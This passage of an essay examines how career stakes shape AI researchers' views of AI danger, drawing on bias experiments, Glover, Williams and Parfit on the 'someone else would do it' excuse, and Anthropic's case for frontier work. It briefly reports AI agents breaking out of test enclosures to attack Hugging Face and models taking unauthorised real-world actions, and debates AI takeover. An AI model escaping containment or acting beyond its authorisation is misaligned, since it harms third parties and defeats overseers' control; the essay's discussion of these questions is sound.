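In 2015, long before he raised the alarm about AI, Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a meeting in London that human-level AI would come "no sooner than 2070" and that governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). The reporter was reminded of Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb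 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

When Hinton was asked the same day whether people could control an AI, he compared it to asking whether a child can control his parents. He acknowledged that biology lets a baby control its mother, but said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

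This is hard to call motivated reasoning, because Hinton hadn't convinced himself that AI was harmless. He expected it to do harm and wanted to find out how to make it anyway. A career can therefore keep a researcher working without making him more optimistic. Expecting human-level AI only after 2070 may still have made it easier for Hinton to continue, since he was in his late sixties and would not have expected to live to see it.

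In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton changed his view of how soon machines might become smarter than people. *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces an interview in which he said he had thought such machines were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". According to MIT Sloan, he had also long believed that computer models were weaker than the brain, and he stopped believing that too. By June 2026, he was telling Fortune (2026) that AI might close the gap with Einstein within about 20 years.

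Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75. He said he had resigned so that he could talk about the dangers of AI (Fortune, 2023), though he also gave his age as a reason. His feelings about his past work seem mixed. He told the New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it (Fortune, 2023). That same week he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he didn't really have regrets, because the work had been a wise choice at the time. He also said he had been unable to sleep for months.

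LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, saw the same products but was not persuaded by Hinton's warning in 2023. According to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, he replied that machines would not dominate people merely because they were smarter, and that the most dominant people are rarely the cleverest.

Yann LeCun still held this view in 2026. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried about extinction and that Anthropic's chief executive was "deluded". At a press conference in Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that current systems mostly reproduce what people already know, except in mathematics and software, and that no superhuman machine can suddenly appear because progress comes gradually in separate fields. He thinks that developing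 AI should be safer than building jet aircraft if suitable safety standards are in place. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, gives the fullest account of the Seoul remarks.

LeCun and Bengio even disagree about what happened at Hugging Face. According to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, LeCun said that OpenAI's agents had done what their makers asked, that their enclosures were full of holes and horribly designed, and that such incidents are entirely preventable. Bengio rejects this as a "dangerous myth". According to the summary on his website, better enclosures alone would leave the world open to more such attacks because the problem is how companies train their agents.

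A suspicious reader could explain each man's view of the danger by his interests. LeCun founded a company, AMI Labs, on the idea that language models are the wrong approach and that AI must learn how the physical world works. The company raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). If language models were about to overtake humanity, LeCun would be wrong about his business as well as the danger. Hinton was near retirement and could speak with little risk to his career. Bengio had stayed at his university, and TIME reported that he had never been tempted by industry's salaries and computers.

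But the suspicious reader would have had an explanation for whatever the three said. If Hinton had stayed calm, the reader could have pointed to his years at Google. LeCun was making much the same argument at Meta before AMI Labs existed, so the new company can't be what first convinced him, although Meta also gave him a stake in AI.

The comparison shows that a long and celebrated career in deep learning doesn't force a researcher to dismiss the danger, since two of the three, Bengio and Hinton, came to fear it. It can't show who is right or who is biased. The three differ in age, employer and temperament, and above all in their technical judgment of how far language models can go. Bengio says he and Hinton reached similar conclusions without talking to each other, but their views aren't fully independent, because Hinton was his mentor and both were reacting to the same few products.

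### Four ways of living with an unwelcome thought

Psychologists have several terms for what may happen when a person's work and beliefs clash. People often use the terms interchangeably, although some describe a change in what the person believes and others a change in what she does or feels responsible for.

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants to be true. Ines, the hypothetical researcher with the cheap training method, would be doing this if she hunted for mistakes in every alarming paper but accepted the comforting ones after reading only the abstract. She might never notice her bias, because each mistake she found could be real.

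*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews the clearest demonstration, a set of experiments in which pairs of students negotiated over a motorcyclist's $100,000 claim against a driver who had hit him. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same case materials and guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy. Both lost money if they were slow to settle.

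When the students knew their roles before they read the case, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap fell to about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. The two groups had the same facts and the same few dollars at stake, so the difference must have arisen mostly while they were reading. Students who already knew their side seem to have noticed and remembered what helped it.

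Experienced negotiators show a similar bias. Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a study of pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, where teachers' unions and school boards each named the districts they thought comparable to their own. The unions chose districts that paid about $700 a year more than those the boards chose. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports the same kind of bias in two earlier experiments, in which bargainers faced a costly strike if they couldn't agree.

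Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, or of acting against a belief. Motivated reasoning is one way to relieve it. If Ines is bothered that she is improving something she fears, she can change her work or persuade herself that the risk is 1% rather than 10%.

In a classic 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students an hour of very dull tasks, such as turning pegs. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Later the students rated how enjoyable the tasks were on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was +1.35 among those paid $1, −0.05 among those paid $20, and −0.45 in a comparison group that had told no lie. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was a good enough excuse for lying, while students paid only $1 had to believe what they had said.

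High pay may corrupt a researcher's beliefs less than one might expect. An engineer with $10 million in stock can admit that she does the work for the money, but a professor on an ordinary salary can't give that reason, so he may have more need to believe that the work is good.

There is now reason to doubt the effect, however. In 2024 David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues published a replication of a later experiment in the same tradition. At 39 laboratories in 19 countries, 4,898 participants wrote essays. Some argued against their own opinion after the experimenters had stressed that they were free to refuse, some did so with little choice, and the rest wrote about a neutral topic. According to the theory, people who feel free to refuse should change their opinions more, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote. The team found no significant difference in opinion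 change between participants who were told they could refuse and those given little choice.

Both of those groups ended up closer to the position they had argued for than the people who wrote neutral essays. Writing an argument may be persuasive whether or not the writer chose to write it. That would matter for researchers who regularly write papers and grant applications about the benefits of AI, but Festinger's followers predicted a different effect. The replication casts doubt on the claim that people reliably change their beliefs to fit what they have freely done. Clashing beliefs can still be uncomfortable. Bengio says the dissonance "became too much" after ChatGPT, and he relieved it by changing his work.

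Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. Barry Staw tested this in 1976 with 240 business students who played a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, while others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. They all then saw several years of good or bad results and decided how much of another $20 million the chosen division should get. Students whose own choice had done badly gave it about $13 million on average. Students who had inherited a failing division, or whose own choice had succeeded, gave about $9 million.

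An AI researcher might likewise spend another five years on a line of work because she has already spent ten, even if she doesn't think it is safe. The parallel isn't exact. Staw's division was failing, while capabilities research has mostly been very successful by its own measures, and a researcher who fears it has to see that success as bad news.

Moral disengagement is Albert Bandura's term for the ways people violate their own standards without feeling guilty. They may shift responsibility to a superior, spread it over a large group, play down the consequences or find a milder name for the act. Ines could keep her estimate at 10% and her belief that endangering people is wrong, but decide that the executives are responsible.

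Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments show that people can be more willing to take part in harming someone when another person inflicts the harm. In the basic version, 26 of 40 participants obeyed orders to give what they were told were electric shocks, up to the maximum of 450 volts. When somebody else delivered the shocks and the participant did a supporting task, 37 of 40 continued to the end. Later researchers have questioned how many participants really believed in the shocks, and an AI company is very different from Milgram's laboratory. Still, hundreds of people contribute to a large model, and nearly all of them do work that resembles the supporting task.

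All four can occur together, but they need different remedies. If Ines is misreading the evidence, someone can show her what she missed, but better evidence won't help if she has read it correctly and handed the responsibility to her managers. Hinton's answer in 2015 fits none of the four very well, because he admitted both the danger and the appeal.

### Should reassurance from AI researchers count for less?

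The experiments suggest an argument for giving less weight to AI researchers who say the danger is small than to equally informed people with nothing to gain. The researchers have a stake in their work being good, and having a stake distorts judgment.

The first premise is true of most careers. Shares, promotions and citations all reward progress, and Bengio's essay adds the wish to see oneself as a good person, which a tenured professor feels as much as an engineer with stock options. But researchers also have a stake in being right about extinction, since it would kill them and their children. Bengio writes that he thinks about his grandchild, then 20 months old. That stake is enormous, but a single researcher can do little to change the outcome, while giving up her job is a certain loss. A worried engineer may therefore have stronger day-to-day reasons to conclude that AI is safe than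 to investigate whether it is.

The premise also leaves out people whose careers give them a stake in the danger being real. A safety researcher's grants, for example, depend on there being a danger to study. If she works at a frontier AI company, she may also have a stake in the company's work being safe.

The lawsuit experiments are good evidence for the second premise. The students had been randomly assigned their roles minutes earlier and only a few dollars were at stake, yet the roles changed how they read the file. The judge's award was also hard to guess, which left room for bias. The probability of an AI catastrophe leaves far more room, because nobody can look up the answer afterwards. On the other hand, researchers spend years learning to distrust their favourite hypotheses, and their colleagues are keen to prove them wrong. Nobody has measured how much of the bias remains when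 AI researchers judge catastrophic risk.

Even someone who accepts both premises must decide how much less weight to give a researcher's judgment when her career is at stake. For illustration, suppose a well-informed person with no stake gives the correct verdict 80% of the time, whether AI is safe or dangerous. If you initially thought the two equally likely and she told you AI was safe, you should be 80% confident that it is.

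Suppose a researcher with a stake has the same knowledge but suppresses half of the alarms she would otherwise have raised. She says AI is safe 90% of the time if it is safe, and 60% of the time if it is dangerous. Her reassurance should raise your confidence that AI is safe only from 50% to 60%, because she is just 1.5 times as likely to give it when AI is safe as when it is dangerous. Suppressing those alarms removes most, but not all, of the value of her reassurance.

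She warns 40% of the time if AI is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. This four-to-one ratio is the same as for the person with no stake, so a warning from her should make you 80% confident of danger. In this example, a warning against one's own interest is exactly as convincing as a neutral person's, though people often say it is especially convincing. It would be more convincing only if her stake mainly kept her from giving doubtful warnings rather than well-founded ones, which may be true of Hinton and Bengio but needs an argument.

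How much to discount a researcher's view because of their stake also depends on whether others can check it. If LeCun says that he has zero concerns, the listener has to rely on his judgment, so his stake matters. It matters less if he argues that an enclosure had particular holes, because a security engineer can check for them. Bengio's estimate of 5 to 20 years is also a judgment and should be treated the same way as LeCun's reassurance.

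The people who know most about frontier models generally work for the companies that make them, so it is hard to find someone equally informed who has nothing to gain. Ignoring these employees would remove their bias but also most of the knowledge.

### When alarm pays

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team and now teaches and invests in AI, thinks the motives of people who raise alarms about AI deserve suspicion. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he lists what they can gain. Companies that train large models can push governments to burden their competitors, including those who release models openly. Entrepreneurs can impress investors, who may assume that a product powerful enough to destroy the world is worth a great deal. People who make frightening predictions get easy publicity and can present themselves as saviours. New safety laws create customers for firms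 that help others comply with them.

Ng also says he has seen people begin with mild statements about danger, receive praise and attention, and become more alarmist. Once they have moved a little in that direction, he says, they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before.

Bengio does have something to gain from his present position. The governments of Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million (about US$216 million) in September 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*. Bengio says there is a plan to secure billions more. LawZero's executive director hopes to expand from about 40 staff to 100 within a year and well over 300 later, and it intends to sell what it builds. Patriquin cites a forecast that the market for products that manage AI's risks will reach $21 billion a year by 2035. The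 director told Patriquin that the staff would still open champagne if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's. He may well mean it, but his staff, possibly more than 300 people by then, would need new jobs.

None of that money existed when Bengio changed his mind, so it can't explain why he did, but it could make changing back harder. A subtler reward is flattery. Part of his fear in 2023 came from thinking that his own unfinished method might supply what language models lacked, and it is flattering for an inventor to think his ideas are powerful enough to be dangerous.

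Ng's list is persuasive about companies but less so about ordinary employees. If "doomer" is a low-status label in Silicon Valley, as Jasmine Sun reports, a junior engineer who calls her employer's product a threat to humanity is unlikely to win much praise at work. LeCun agrees with Ng about the danger of rules that favour big companies but disagrees with him about the publicity. De Agostini reports that LeCun called talk of AI killing everyone the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Such talk may attract some investors and frighten customers, in which case the reward for alarm depends on the audience.

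People who keep building AI also have access to far more money than those who want to slow it down. When Anthropic went public, its employees held stock worth roughly a thousand times LawZero's government award. That comparison mixes private wealth with a research grant, and some of Anthropic's shareholders are themselves alarmed about AI.

Researchers in both camps feel pressure to stay consistent with what they have said before. LeCun has said publicly that he has no concerns, and Ng has spent years calling fears of extinction exaggerated. It would now be embarrassing for either to change his mind as Bengio did.

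Finding a motive for a belief does not refute it. A chemist employed by a cigarette company may be telling the truth when he says a new filter works, and a fire-alarm salesman may be right that the wiring is faulty. At the end of his letter, Ng admits that other people's motives are hard to guess, declares his own support for open-source AI, and says that arguments about substance should carry the most weight. By that standard, his list is a reason to check what alarmed people claim, but not a reason to think they are wrong.

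### What might reduce the bias

Warning people that they may be biased seems to do little. Babcock and Loewenstein describe an experiment in which students learned about the bias before they negotiated. The students got better at predicting their opponents' bias but did not change their own estimates. Bengio asks researchers on both sides to show humility and look for the emotions behind their certainty. This is decent advice, but readers can easily apply it to others and not to themselves.

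Asking the students to write the best case for the other side didn't help either, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case did. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. This may be because someone can write a fine essay for the other side without doubting her own.

AI researchers could look for flaws in their own conclusions with little extra work. Anyone who writes that a method is safe enough to release could add a page on how that conclusion might be wrong, and anyone who forecasts a catastrophe could name the weakest step in the forecast. Bengio did something similar in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He was already worried by then, but he set out the arguments for and against worrying, first of all for himself, because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not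 worry".

Learning the facts before learning one's role can also help. The students who read the file before they knew their roles were much closer to agreement. Researchers can't forget who pays them, but a company could give its safety results to outside reviewers without naming the model or its maker, and ask for a verdict before revealing either. Reviewers might guess the maker of a famous model, though that would be harder from a table of test results.

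Staw's experiment suggests that the person who starts a project should not be the one who decides whether to continue it, because students who had inherited a failing division were less eager to rescue it than those who had chosen it. The person who decides needs to know enough to judge the work and must not depend on the founder for a job. Separating the two roles would also be sensible at LawZero, where Bengio is both founder and scientific director.

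Researchers could also write down in advance what would change their minds. The 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom includes an example of what happens when they don't. Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, had predicted that no machine would be able to describe the content of a picture for at least twenty years. A month later, Google announced a system that captioned a photograph "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system made automatic associations and did not understand what it saw. He may have been right, though he acknowledged that human intelligence might be no different, in which case he was wrong. But because he hadn't said beforehand what would count as understanding, nobody could tell whether the system had proved him wrong.

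LeCun and Bengio could test their disagreement about Hugging Face. LeCun could approve the design of an enclosure before a company tests its agents in it. If the agents then broke out, he could no longer blame a flaw he would have spotted. If several generations of stronger models stayed inside, Bengio would have less reason to fear escapes of that kind, and he could say now how many generations that would take.

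## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that "if I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023). The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the same excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). His main example was a scientist who thinks his country shouldn't be researching chemical weapons but takes a job doing so because another scientist would otherwise have it. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Glover remarked that if the excuse works, it justifies almost anything, since there is always somebody willing to work as a hired killer.

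Spelled out, this replaceability argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If I refuse to do the work, someone else will do it.
2. That person will cause at least as much harm as I would.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
4. So it isn't wrong for me to do the work.

Facts about job markets and the history of science can help show whether someone else would do the work and how much harm that person would do. They can't settle whether only outcomes matter. Glover broadly thought so, and Bernard Williams disagreed.

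Hinton was excusing work he had already done. Ines's task is harder because she hasn't yet shared her cheap training method and must guess who else would find it and when.

### The chemist and his keener rival

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to a contemporary without scruples, who would pursue the research with greater zeal. He wants George to have the job partly because the other man's zeal worries him.

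Williams thought a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, would tell George to accept the job and would find the answer obvious. By this reasoning, taking the job changes the total harm by h − r·s, where h is the harm George would add by taking it, s is the harm his substitute would add, and r is the degree to which the substitute would replace him, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

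| Case | h | s | r | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally harmful substitute, likely to be hired | 10 | 10 | 0.9 | +1 |
| More harmful substitute, likely to be hired | 8 | 10 | 0.9 | −1 |
| More harmful substitute, break-even point | 8 | 10 | 0.8 | 0 |
| More harmful substitute, hard to find | 8 | 10 | 0.5 | +3 |
| Less harmful substitute, certain to be hired | 15 | 10 | 1 | +5 |

Suppose George and his rival would each do 10 units of harm in the job, and there is a 90% chance that the laboratory would hire the rival if George declined, and a 10% chance that the job would stay empty. The expected harm is 10 units if George accepts and 9 if he declines. Accepting therefore adds 1 unit, so it is a mistake to blame him for all 10 or to say that he makes no difference.

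If George would do only 8 units of harm because he would work half-heartedly, taking the job reduces the total harm when r, the chance that the laboratory finds someone else, is above 0.8, and increases it when r is below 0.8. His decision may therefore depend on whether that chance is 75% or 85%, which he is in no position to know.

The argument fails if George would do more harm than his rival because he is more effective, even if the rival is certain to get the job otherwise. AI companies hire people because they seem better at the work than the other applicants, so the argument works much better for a reluctant chemist of modest ability than for a brilliant AI researcher. Glover considered a scientist who takes the weapons job and works just hard enough to avoid being fired. A researcher with a few million dollars in unvested stock has good reason not to try this, since being fired could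 mean losing the stock.

If there is a 90% chance that a colleague would have found Ines's method almost immediately, the number of expected deaths attributable to her drops from eight million to 800,000, which is still enormous. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) warned against ignoring small chances of very large effects. He imagined nuclear engineers who ignore any one-in-a-million risk. If there are many reactors with many parts, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, a catastrophe will come fairly soon.

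The same calculation applies to benefits. If Ines's method would also speed up the search for new medicines, the colleague who would have found it anyway would have brought most of those benefits too. A researcher who discounts the harm by 90% because she is replaceable should discount the lives she expects to save by the same amount.

### Timing, other jobs and the effect of a refusal

The formula leaves out time. If a rival would find Ines's method six months after her, r is 0 for six months and close to 1 after that. The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. Safety researchers might finish a test that catches deceptive models, and companies might buy more computers and then advance faster once they had the method. The claim that someone else would have done it may be true over ten years but not over one, which should matter to a person who expects dangerous systems within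 a few years.

The sum also leaves out the harm George's rival would do elsewhere, since he would look for another job if George took this one. If he did 7 units of harm at a second weapons laboratory instead of 10 at this one, George's acceptance would prevent only 3. With h at 8 and r at 0.9, taking the job would then increase the harm by 5.3 units, rather than reduce it by 1 as in the simple sum. The runner-up for a job at one frontier company may well end up at another, so this correction could be large in AI. If the rival would go on to make vaccines instead, the correction would strengthen the case for taking the job.

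George can also choose other work, at least in theory. Glover pointed out that someone who turns down a weapons job on principle is likely to look for something useful to do, while the other applicants probably don't choose their projects for their usefulness. So if George leaves the job to a rival, the world may gain something of above-average value from George and lose only something of average value from the rival.

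A refusal can influence other people too. If colleagues respect the scientist, his taking the job makes weapons research look a little more respectable. Other candidates who miss out will only complain about the shortage of jobs. A refusal on principle slightly improves the moral climate of science. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Refusing also leaves the scientist free to campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite.

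These effects can build on themselves in what Glover called a spiral, as when people sell a currency and others lose confidence and sell too. If several respected researchers refused to work on a dangerous method, the next person might find it easier to refuse, although nobody can say how many it would take to start a spiral. Most people attract little attention, but Glover thought someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could make a great difference by refusing to go along. Hinton's departure from Google, for example, made news around the world.

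Glover also worried about what the job would do to the person who took it. Someone who secretly works slowly in a laboratory he despises has to deceive his colleagues every day, and such dishonesty is hard to confine to his work. He may also come to feel disgusted with himself, however good his reasons, and people who lose their self-respect often behave worse in general.

Williams doubted that such side effects would change the utilitarian answer in George's case. George isn't a public figure, and other chemists have probably already made up their minds about weapons work. He also argued that if taking the job is right, a consistent utilitarian should regard George's disgust as irrational and give it little or no weight. Glover conceded that one can always invent a case in which the side effects are too small to change the answer. His own example, a scientist with little influence, a large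 family and almost no chance of other work, is close to George's case. Most AI researchers are in a different position because they have other offers.

### Are leading AI researchers replaceable?

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. They took this as a sign that discoveries come when a field is ready for them.

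AI has similar cases. In the winter of 2013–14, two teams, one in Amsterdam and the other at DeepMind, posted papers within four weeks of each other on the variational autoencoder, a way of training a neural network to generate new images. If either team had not published, the method would have reached the public less than a month later.

Hinton's career provides evidence on both sides. One of his most influential papers, written with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams in 1986, showed how neural networks could learn useful features through backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it. Somebody else would clearly have developed the method, because several people already had. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying mathematics in 1970, Paul Werbos described its use in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and Yann LeCun published a version in 1985.

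In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The result persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks. But a group in Switzerland had already won smaller image contests in 2011 with similar networks trained on the same kind of chips, so without Hinton's team a comparable result might have come only a year or two later.

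When Hinton left Google, a commenter on LessWrong's *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* called him one of the few people who "definitely does not get to say" that someone else would have done it. The commenter gave no argument, but there is one. Hinton kept working on neural networks through long periods when most researchers had given up on them, and he trained students who carried on. That persistence would have been harder to replace than any of his results. His excuse seems good if it means that the world would have had deep learning by 2040 without him, but much weaker if it means that the world would have had ChatGPT in 2022.

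Lists of simultaneous discoveries can overstate how often someone else would have made a discovery, because people remember coincidences and forget the discoveries that only one person was close to making. The lists can also understate it, because researchers who were a few months behind usually drop the project once somebody publishes, and no list includes them.

Studies of scientists who die suddenly offer some evidence of how replaceable researchers are. In 2010 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang examined the unexpected deaths of 112 eminent life scientists and found a lasting fall of 5% to 8% in their co-authors' quality-adjusted publications. In 2019 Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin reported that after such deaths outsiders moved into the dead scientist's field with new ideas, and that their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. A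 field may therefore do well after losing a leading scientist, even though her collaborators find her hard to replace. Newcomers to frontier AI, unlike those in the life sciences, need computing power that only a few companies can provide.

The scarcity of AI talent seems to weaken this argument. The journalist Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that very few people have the technical ability to build frontier AI and that "talent is incredibly scarce", as the salaries show. She thinks the personal beliefs of this small group therefore matter a great deal. But she also found that some of them carry on out of techno-determinism, the belief that the technology will arrive whatever anyone chooses. A researcher may therefore believe that anyone could have done her job, even though recruiters tell her she is almost impossible to replace.

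A researcher can be very valuable to her employer even if someone else would soon have done the same work, because companies pay for an advantage over their rivals. If she can bring a new method to OpenAI three months before Google finds it, those months may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to OpenAI, even though the world gets the method only three months early. High pay is good evidence that she is hard for her employer to replace, but poor evidence that the whole field would slow down for long without her. If the field's progress is what endangers people, her effect on that progress matters more than how hard she is to replace.

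For most single ideas, then, r is probably high over a year or two and much lower over a few weeks. No study measures r for frontier AI. It will presumably rise if AI systems take over more of the research, because the substitute would then be a program the company can run as many times as it likes.

### When many people have the same excuse

Suppose there are ten jobs at a weapons laboratory and a hundred qualified chemists. Each of the ten who accept can say that ninety others were available. But if ninety-five of the hundred refused, at least five jobs would stay empty. Each chemist is relying on the same pool of substitutes, who can replace one or two people who refuse but not everyone. The large biological weapons programmes of the twentieth century could not have existed without biologists willing to lead them.

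Parfit offered a simpler case. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither made any difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued in 1984 that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To keep innocent people out of the set, he defined the guilty group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The victim would have lived if the two gunmen and an uninvolved third person had all acted differently, but the third person isn't in the group because the gunmen alone could have prevented the death.

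George's case differs somewhat from the shooting, in which both gunmen fire. If George takes the job, his rival never does the research he would otherwise have done. Frontier AI is closer to the shooting, because several companies are training similar models at the same time, and the people each company says would build them anyway are already doing so.

Other harms grow by amounts too small to notice. Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they have moral doubts about doing it again, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred villagers' bowls, which hold a hundred beans each. No bandit takes a noticeable amount from anyone, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that if a hundred people's similar acts together cause a noticeable harm, each has caused a hundredth of it. Parfit's "Harmless Torturer", which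 New Statesman retold, makes a similar point with a thousand torturers and a thousand victims.

An AI researcher who makes training 0.1% cheaper is in something like the bandits' position, because nobody could detect her contribution in the finished model. The comparison works less well if catastrophe has a sharp threshold, as an election does, where votes short of a majority achieve nothing. But nobody knows where such a threshold would be for AI, so each improvement has some small chance of crossing it, and that chance counts towards the expected harm of her work.

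Parfit later changed his mind about sets of acts. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he admitted, "I now believe that the mistake was mine". He now argued that people should do whatever has the best expected results, given what they have reason to believe about others, and that groups neither make decisions of their own nor deserve blame apart from their members. He also noted that it would be hard to know that either of two shots was superfluous. A gunman who can't be sure that the other will fire has ample reason not to fire, even without a principle about groups. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) cites later philosophers who still debated his earlier view.

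The draft has a helpful picture of why individual good sense may not be enough, in which higher ground represents better outcomes. A researcher who thinks her resignation would change nothing believes she is in a flat valley, where no single person's step leads uphill, although people could climb out together. A company that thinks stopping alone would make things worse believes it is on a lower peak, where any step taken alone leads downhill, although a higher peak is in sight.

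Glover thought it unfair to stop pushing a car uphill, because the others must push harder, but saw nothing unfair in not voting, because nobody else's vote becomes more tiring. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes, objects that shirking may be unfair whether or not it burdens anyone. In AI research, publishing a risky result that half the field had held back seems unfair by either standard, because the researcher who published it would collect the credit the others had given up.

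### Anthropic's case for building at the frontier

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company has since defended its position with a version of the replaceability argument. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it called its strategy a "calculated bet". It argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, it had also argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so studying them requires access to such models.

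Jacob Coxon worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic before he resigned. According to Nolan, he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival will act as responsibly.

The argument depends on rivals who would carry on without Anthropic, and there is good evidence that they could. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its newest model was only slightly ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of AI capabilities and was three points behind it on another. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on the second index, four points behind Claude. If Anthropic had closed that week, most of its customers could have switched without losing much.

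It is less certain that rivals would carry on regardless of what Anthropic did. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, soon after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But Nolan also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents. This suggests that the companies might pause again.

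The three leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are also much harder to replace together than one at a time. Mowshowitz noted a very large gap between the best models that companies keep to themselves and the best ones that anyone can download, none of which was in the same class as Fable. If all three companies stopped, others would probably catch up, but they would have some distance to go. So "someone else would build it" is a weaker claim when all three make it than when Anthropic makes it alone.

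Anthropic's argument also requires the company to do less harm than those that would take its place. Coxon gives this some support, since he thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". But a company that understands the danger better than its rivals can still build much the same thing at much the same speed, and Coxon concluded that neither company was acting responsibly. Models from both had taken unauthorised actions in the real world.

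Anthropic may also increase the harm other companies do, because a strong competitor makes them hurry. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's work adds 6 units of harm. The same work done by its rivals would add 10, but without Anthropic they would do only 80% of it, adding 8. Anthropic's existence then reduces the harm by 2 units. But if its presence also leads OpenAI and Google to add 3 units they otherwise wouldn't have, the total is 1 unit higher than it would be without Anthropic. This worry is more serious when the gap between the companies is narrow, since a lead of three or four points on an index leaves little time for caution and gives the others good reason to speed up.

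Some researchers fear AI so much that they would never work on more capable models for a company they thought reckless. Anthropic's reputation may persuade them to do that work there, which would give the field skilled workers it would otherwise have lost without replacement. But Anthropic also gives such people a place to do safety research. Nobody has counted how many of its staff fit this description.

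Critics often object that every competitor can make the same argument, and several have made it. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through a lawsuit between them. The founders of Anthropic later decided that someone other than OpenAI should be at the frontier. Musk signed a public letter in March 2023 asking for a pause in training the most powerful models, and announced an AI company of his own that July.

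Anthropic could still be right despite this history, since one company must be the most careful, or at least tied for it. But if four companies each claim to be more careful than all the rest, at least three are wrong, though their staff may be just as sincere as the fourth's. An outsider therefore learns very little from the claim. She would learn more from an independent inspection, or from seeing a company give up a profitable release that its rivals had gone ahead with.

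The history also suggests that the argument grows stronger as people act on it. Each founder accepted that AI was coming regardless and added another well-funded company to the race, which made it more likely to come soon. Ten years after Altman's email, the case that nobody could stop AI was much stronger, partly for this reason.

An Anthropic employee can't comfortably defend her work by arguing both that the company makes the world safer and that someone else would do her job if she didn't. If the company does make the world safer, she doesn't need an excuse for helping it, and being easy to replace only means that her work makes less difference. If the company makes the world more dangerous, the first argument is wrong and she has only the second.

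### Taking part without making a difference

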